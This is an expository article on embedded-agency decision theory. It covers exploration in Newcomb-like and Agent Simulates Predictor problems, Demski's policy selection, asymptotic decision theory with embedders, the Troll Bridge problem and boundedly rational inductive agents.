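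A commenter under *Decision theory*, the forum version of one part of *Embedded Agency*, proposed that the agent stay slightly uncertain about which action it will take, without ever acting on that uncertainty. Garrabrant answered that the uncertainty would then be unjustified, since the agent never takes the other action. But an agent that actually explores, by continuing to try everything, will sometimes try something it can't undo, such as switching itself off.

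Garrabrant added that trying an action can have a different result from choosing it. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent and puts $1,000,000 × p in the opaque box, where p is the probability it assigns to the agent taking one box. The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so p is the same whether the agent explores or not. The agent therefore learns that taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more, as in CDT's argument, and does so almost every day. The predictor learns this too, so p falls close to zero. In ASP the predictor has even less computing power, and the agent fails in the same way.

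### Choosing a policy before the forecast is known

*Predictable Exploration* attributes this failure to experiments that nobody can foresee. If the agent predictably took one box now and then, it would find the box full on those occasions. The post describes two difficulties with this approach. An agent that can foresee its own experiments is again certain of its action, so it has no reliable estimates for the alternatives. And in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates gives its opponent a safe opportunity to defect.

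For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the post suggests trying out policies rather than actions. NicerBot, for example, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects its opponent to, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. A cunning opponent might still defect until the agent switches to a more generous policy. To keep the agent from predicting its own experiments, the post uses the beliefs of an inductor that has run for less time, though any reasoner that runs for longer can still predict them.

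Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, turned this into a decision procedure with two stages:

1. Run the inductor for f(n) days, where f(n) is much smaller than n, such as log n. Use its beliefs to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes Pₙ as input and outputs an action. Usually pick the best policy, and occasionally try another.
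2. Run the inductor up to day n, give Pₙ to the chosen policy, and take the action it outputs.

The early inductor may not yet have probabilities for statements long enough to mention n, so it estimates the utility for an unspecified number x with f(x) = f(n). The list of policies has to grow slowly, because otherwise most policies on it would have poor estimates and the one that looked best would usually be overrated. Demski expected that a suitable growth rate exists but didn't work it out.

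In ASP, the predictor runs the inductor for g(n) days, which is more than f(n) and less than n. Suppose the early stage lasts 1,000 days, the predictor runs for a million and the agent for a billion:

1. On day 1,000, the agent can't work out the forecast. It has learned, though, that a predictor with so much more computation will foresee which policy it picks.
2. It compares two policies. One takes one box whatever Pₙ contains. The other takes the action that looks better according to Pₙ, which will be both boxes, because Pₙ includes the forecast. The agent expects about $1,000,000 from the first and $1,000 from the second.
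3. It picks the first. The predictor repeats the 1,000 days, arrives at the same policy and fills the box.
4. By the last day, the agent knows that the box is full. Its policy ignores this, and it receives $1,000,000.

The agent's experiments support the comparison in step 2. The predictor can reproduce the early stage, including these experiments, so the opaque box is empty whenever the agent tries the second policy. With ordinary exploration, the box would still have been full.

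The best policy depends on how the predictor responds to probabilities. If it fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure the agent will take only one box, the agent can take both boxes in just under 5% of cases and receive nearly $1,000,050 on average. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent does best by taking one box every time.

The same procedure handles counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks the agent for money because a coin came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, the predictor would have paid the agent a larger sum, but only if it expected the agent to pay after tails. A digit of π can replace the coin. If the early stage can't calculate the digit, paying looks like the best policy, so the agent pays.

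### When to choose the policy

If the early stage in the ASP example lasted two million days, the agent would know the forecast before it picked a policy. It would then assume the same amount in the opaque box for every policy, so taking both boxes would again look $1,000 better. Stopping on day 2 avoids this, but the prices on day 2 are mostly arbitrary, so a policy based on them is too. A commenter suggested that the agent look for problems like ASP at the very beginning and decide immediately. Demski replied that the initial beliefs aren't good enough to recognize such problems or decide how to handle them.

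A slowly growing f protects against weaker predictors but slows learning. If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, the early stage reaches day 1,000 only when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. The agent must also stop accommodating predictors that are sufficiently weak. For example, it should take both boxes against a "predictor" that consists of the single line "return 2", because that program doesn't respond to the agent at all.

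In a comment under *Predictable Exploration*, Demski argued that an inductor quite likely has a suitable period for choosing, because it can come to trust the predictor without a proof, but the agent doesn't know when this period is. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* calls the whole procedure a dirty trick, because it depends on choosing f carefully and gives no guidance on how to do so.

Richard Ngo later asked whether one more level would solve this, with a still earlier inductor deciding how to use the early one. Demski thought it better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. Martín Soto argued that no general solution is possible, because an inductor can take in too little information by stopping too early or too much by stopping too late. Choosing the right stopping point requires already knowing which information is harmful, and finding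 that out requires thinking about that information. Extra levels protect better against harmful information, but they also give power to an inductor that knows even less.

Demski sees the choice of f as part of a larger difficulty with asking what the agent could have done. A decision problem is a function when seen from outside, since we can substitute different agents and compare the results, but it is a constant program for the agent inside it. The agent can treat the problem as a function again by going back to an early state of its beliefs. But each early state gives a different function, and Demski sees no reason to call any of them the correct one.

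### Asymptotic decision theory

Another approach gives the agent several such functions and lets experience eliminate the wrong ones. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent with a finite list of strategies and a finite list of embedders. An embedder is a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff, possibly with some randomness. Each day, the agent does the following:

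1. It puts itself into each embedder as the strategy, and discards any embedder whose expected payoff differs from what the agent really receives.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates how much the best strategy would earn.
3. It picks the embedder with the highest figure and plays the best strategy for it.

One embedder for ASP replaces both the agent and the program that the predictor forecasts. With this embedder, "always take one box" earns $1,000,000 and "always take both" earns $1,000, so the agent takes one box. The agent doesn't need to explore, because it can evaluate a strategy in an embedder without playing it.

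This result assumes that the agent learns to use the right embedder. Suppose the list also has an embedder that replaces only the agent and leaves the forecast unchanged. While the agent reliably takes one box, this embedder gives the correct payoff for the agent itself, so it passes step 1. It also predicts $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, so the agent switches to taking both. Once the agent reliably does that, the same embedder predicts only $1,000 for taking both, and the agent switches back, so it can't settle on either action. The write-up describes a similar instability when the agent plays Chicken against a copy of itself.

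The lists also have to be finite. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, and an infinite list contains, for each n, an embedder that predicts n shocks and then rewards forever. However many shocks the agent has received, some embedder still predicts that the next press will bring the first reward, so the agent keeps pressing. The theory also treats each decision separately, and its agent doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

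An earlier paper on the theory stated a theorem that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list, but the write-up gives a counterexample. A predictor works out which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny and is itself worth $10. The agent takes each box about half the time and earns about $5 on average, while a program that always took the plain box would earn about $500 from the same boxes. The write-up replaces the theorem with a conjecture about a narrower class of problems, but its author suspects the conjecture is also false.

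### Troll Bridge

Löb's theorem can also mislead agents that reason with probabilities. In the Troll Bridge problem, which comes from Eisenstat's counterexample about proof length, an agent can stay and receive 5, or cross a bridge and receive 10. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment rather than because crossing looks best.

An agent that starts out with a low opinion of crossing never learns better, because it crosses only as an experiment and the bridge always blows up. Demski sketches a proof that policy selection eventually fails even if the agent starts out with a high opinion of crossing:

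1. Suppose that by the end of the early stage, the theorem prover has proved that crossing yields 0.
2. If the early stage is long enough for the agent's beliefs to respect such proofs, crossing doesn't look best. The agent then crosses only as an experiment.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses, so crossing does yield 0.
4. The theorem prover can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing yields 0.

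The agent may cross safely thousands of times before it finds this proof, and then stop. A smaller f(n) only delays the proof, as long as f(n) keeps growing. The agent's ability to weigh risks doesn't help, because it is now certain that crossing leads to the explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion left it with 4.99.

Troll Bridge isn't fair in Slepnev's sense, since the payoff depends on why the agent crosses. But that doesn't justify the agent's certainty, since the agent gets 10 whenever it crosses because it expects to do well.

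The proof depends on step 2, in which a proof changes the agent's beliefs. *Passing Troll Bridge* blocks this step by using a trader's wealth to limit how many shares it can buy or sell at once. In its version of the problem, crossing is worth 1 and staying is worth 0.5. A trader called the enforcer starts with a lot of money and buys shares in a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, which keeps the price above 50.5 cents. The agent therefore crosses, each share pays $1, and the enforcer gets richer at the expense of its opponents. If a proof of an explosion appeared, the other traders couldn't bet enough on it to outweigh the enforcer, and the agent would cross anyway. So Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the proof never appears.

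The post doesn't prove that the enforcer keeps its lead, although this seems very likely because its opponents make losing bets. It also assumes that the theorem prover doesn't report explosions sooner than safe crossings. With the new limit, some traders can exploit the market, so it no longer meets the definition of a logical inductor. According to the post, all the main theorems about logical inductors still hold. Demski finds this kind of solution unprincipled because the agent crosses only if its beliefs follow proofs loosely. If they followed proofs more closely, they would be better by any ordinary standard for beliefs, but the agent would stop crossing.

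### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues do without estimates for rejected actions. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and only the action it takes has a reward. Each time, it chooses an action and states an estimate of the reward. It also considers a list of hypotheses. These are efficiently computable programs that each recommend an action and promise a reward for it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* satisfies two conditions:

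- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it again and again by doing what it recommends. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

The agent can meet these conditions by holding an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder decides the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth, but a small regular allowance lets them bid again occasionally. In the 5-and-10 problem, a hypothesis that promises 10 for the $10 bill outbids one that promises 5 for the $5 bill, and then receives the 10 it promised. A hypothesis that values the $10 bill at nothing can't outbid anyone, so it does no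 harm, and the agent doesn't need random exploration.

If a hypothesis can identify an option that yields at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will be at least that amount in the long run. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking only the opaque box always yields $1,000,000, so the agent learns to do that. Two agents of this kind can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the theory allows other outcomes.

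In ASP, the same guarantee makes the agent take both boxes if one of its hypotheses can simulate the predictor. This hypothesis calculates the amount X in the opaque box, recommends both boxes and promises X + $1,000. This promise is always met, so the agent's rewards must average at least X + $1,000. Taking one box yields only X, so in the long run the agent must take both boxes almost every time. The agent still tests the hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $1,000,000. The predictor is too weak to predict all of these tests, so the agent often finds the opaque box empty, as it does with unpredictable exploration.
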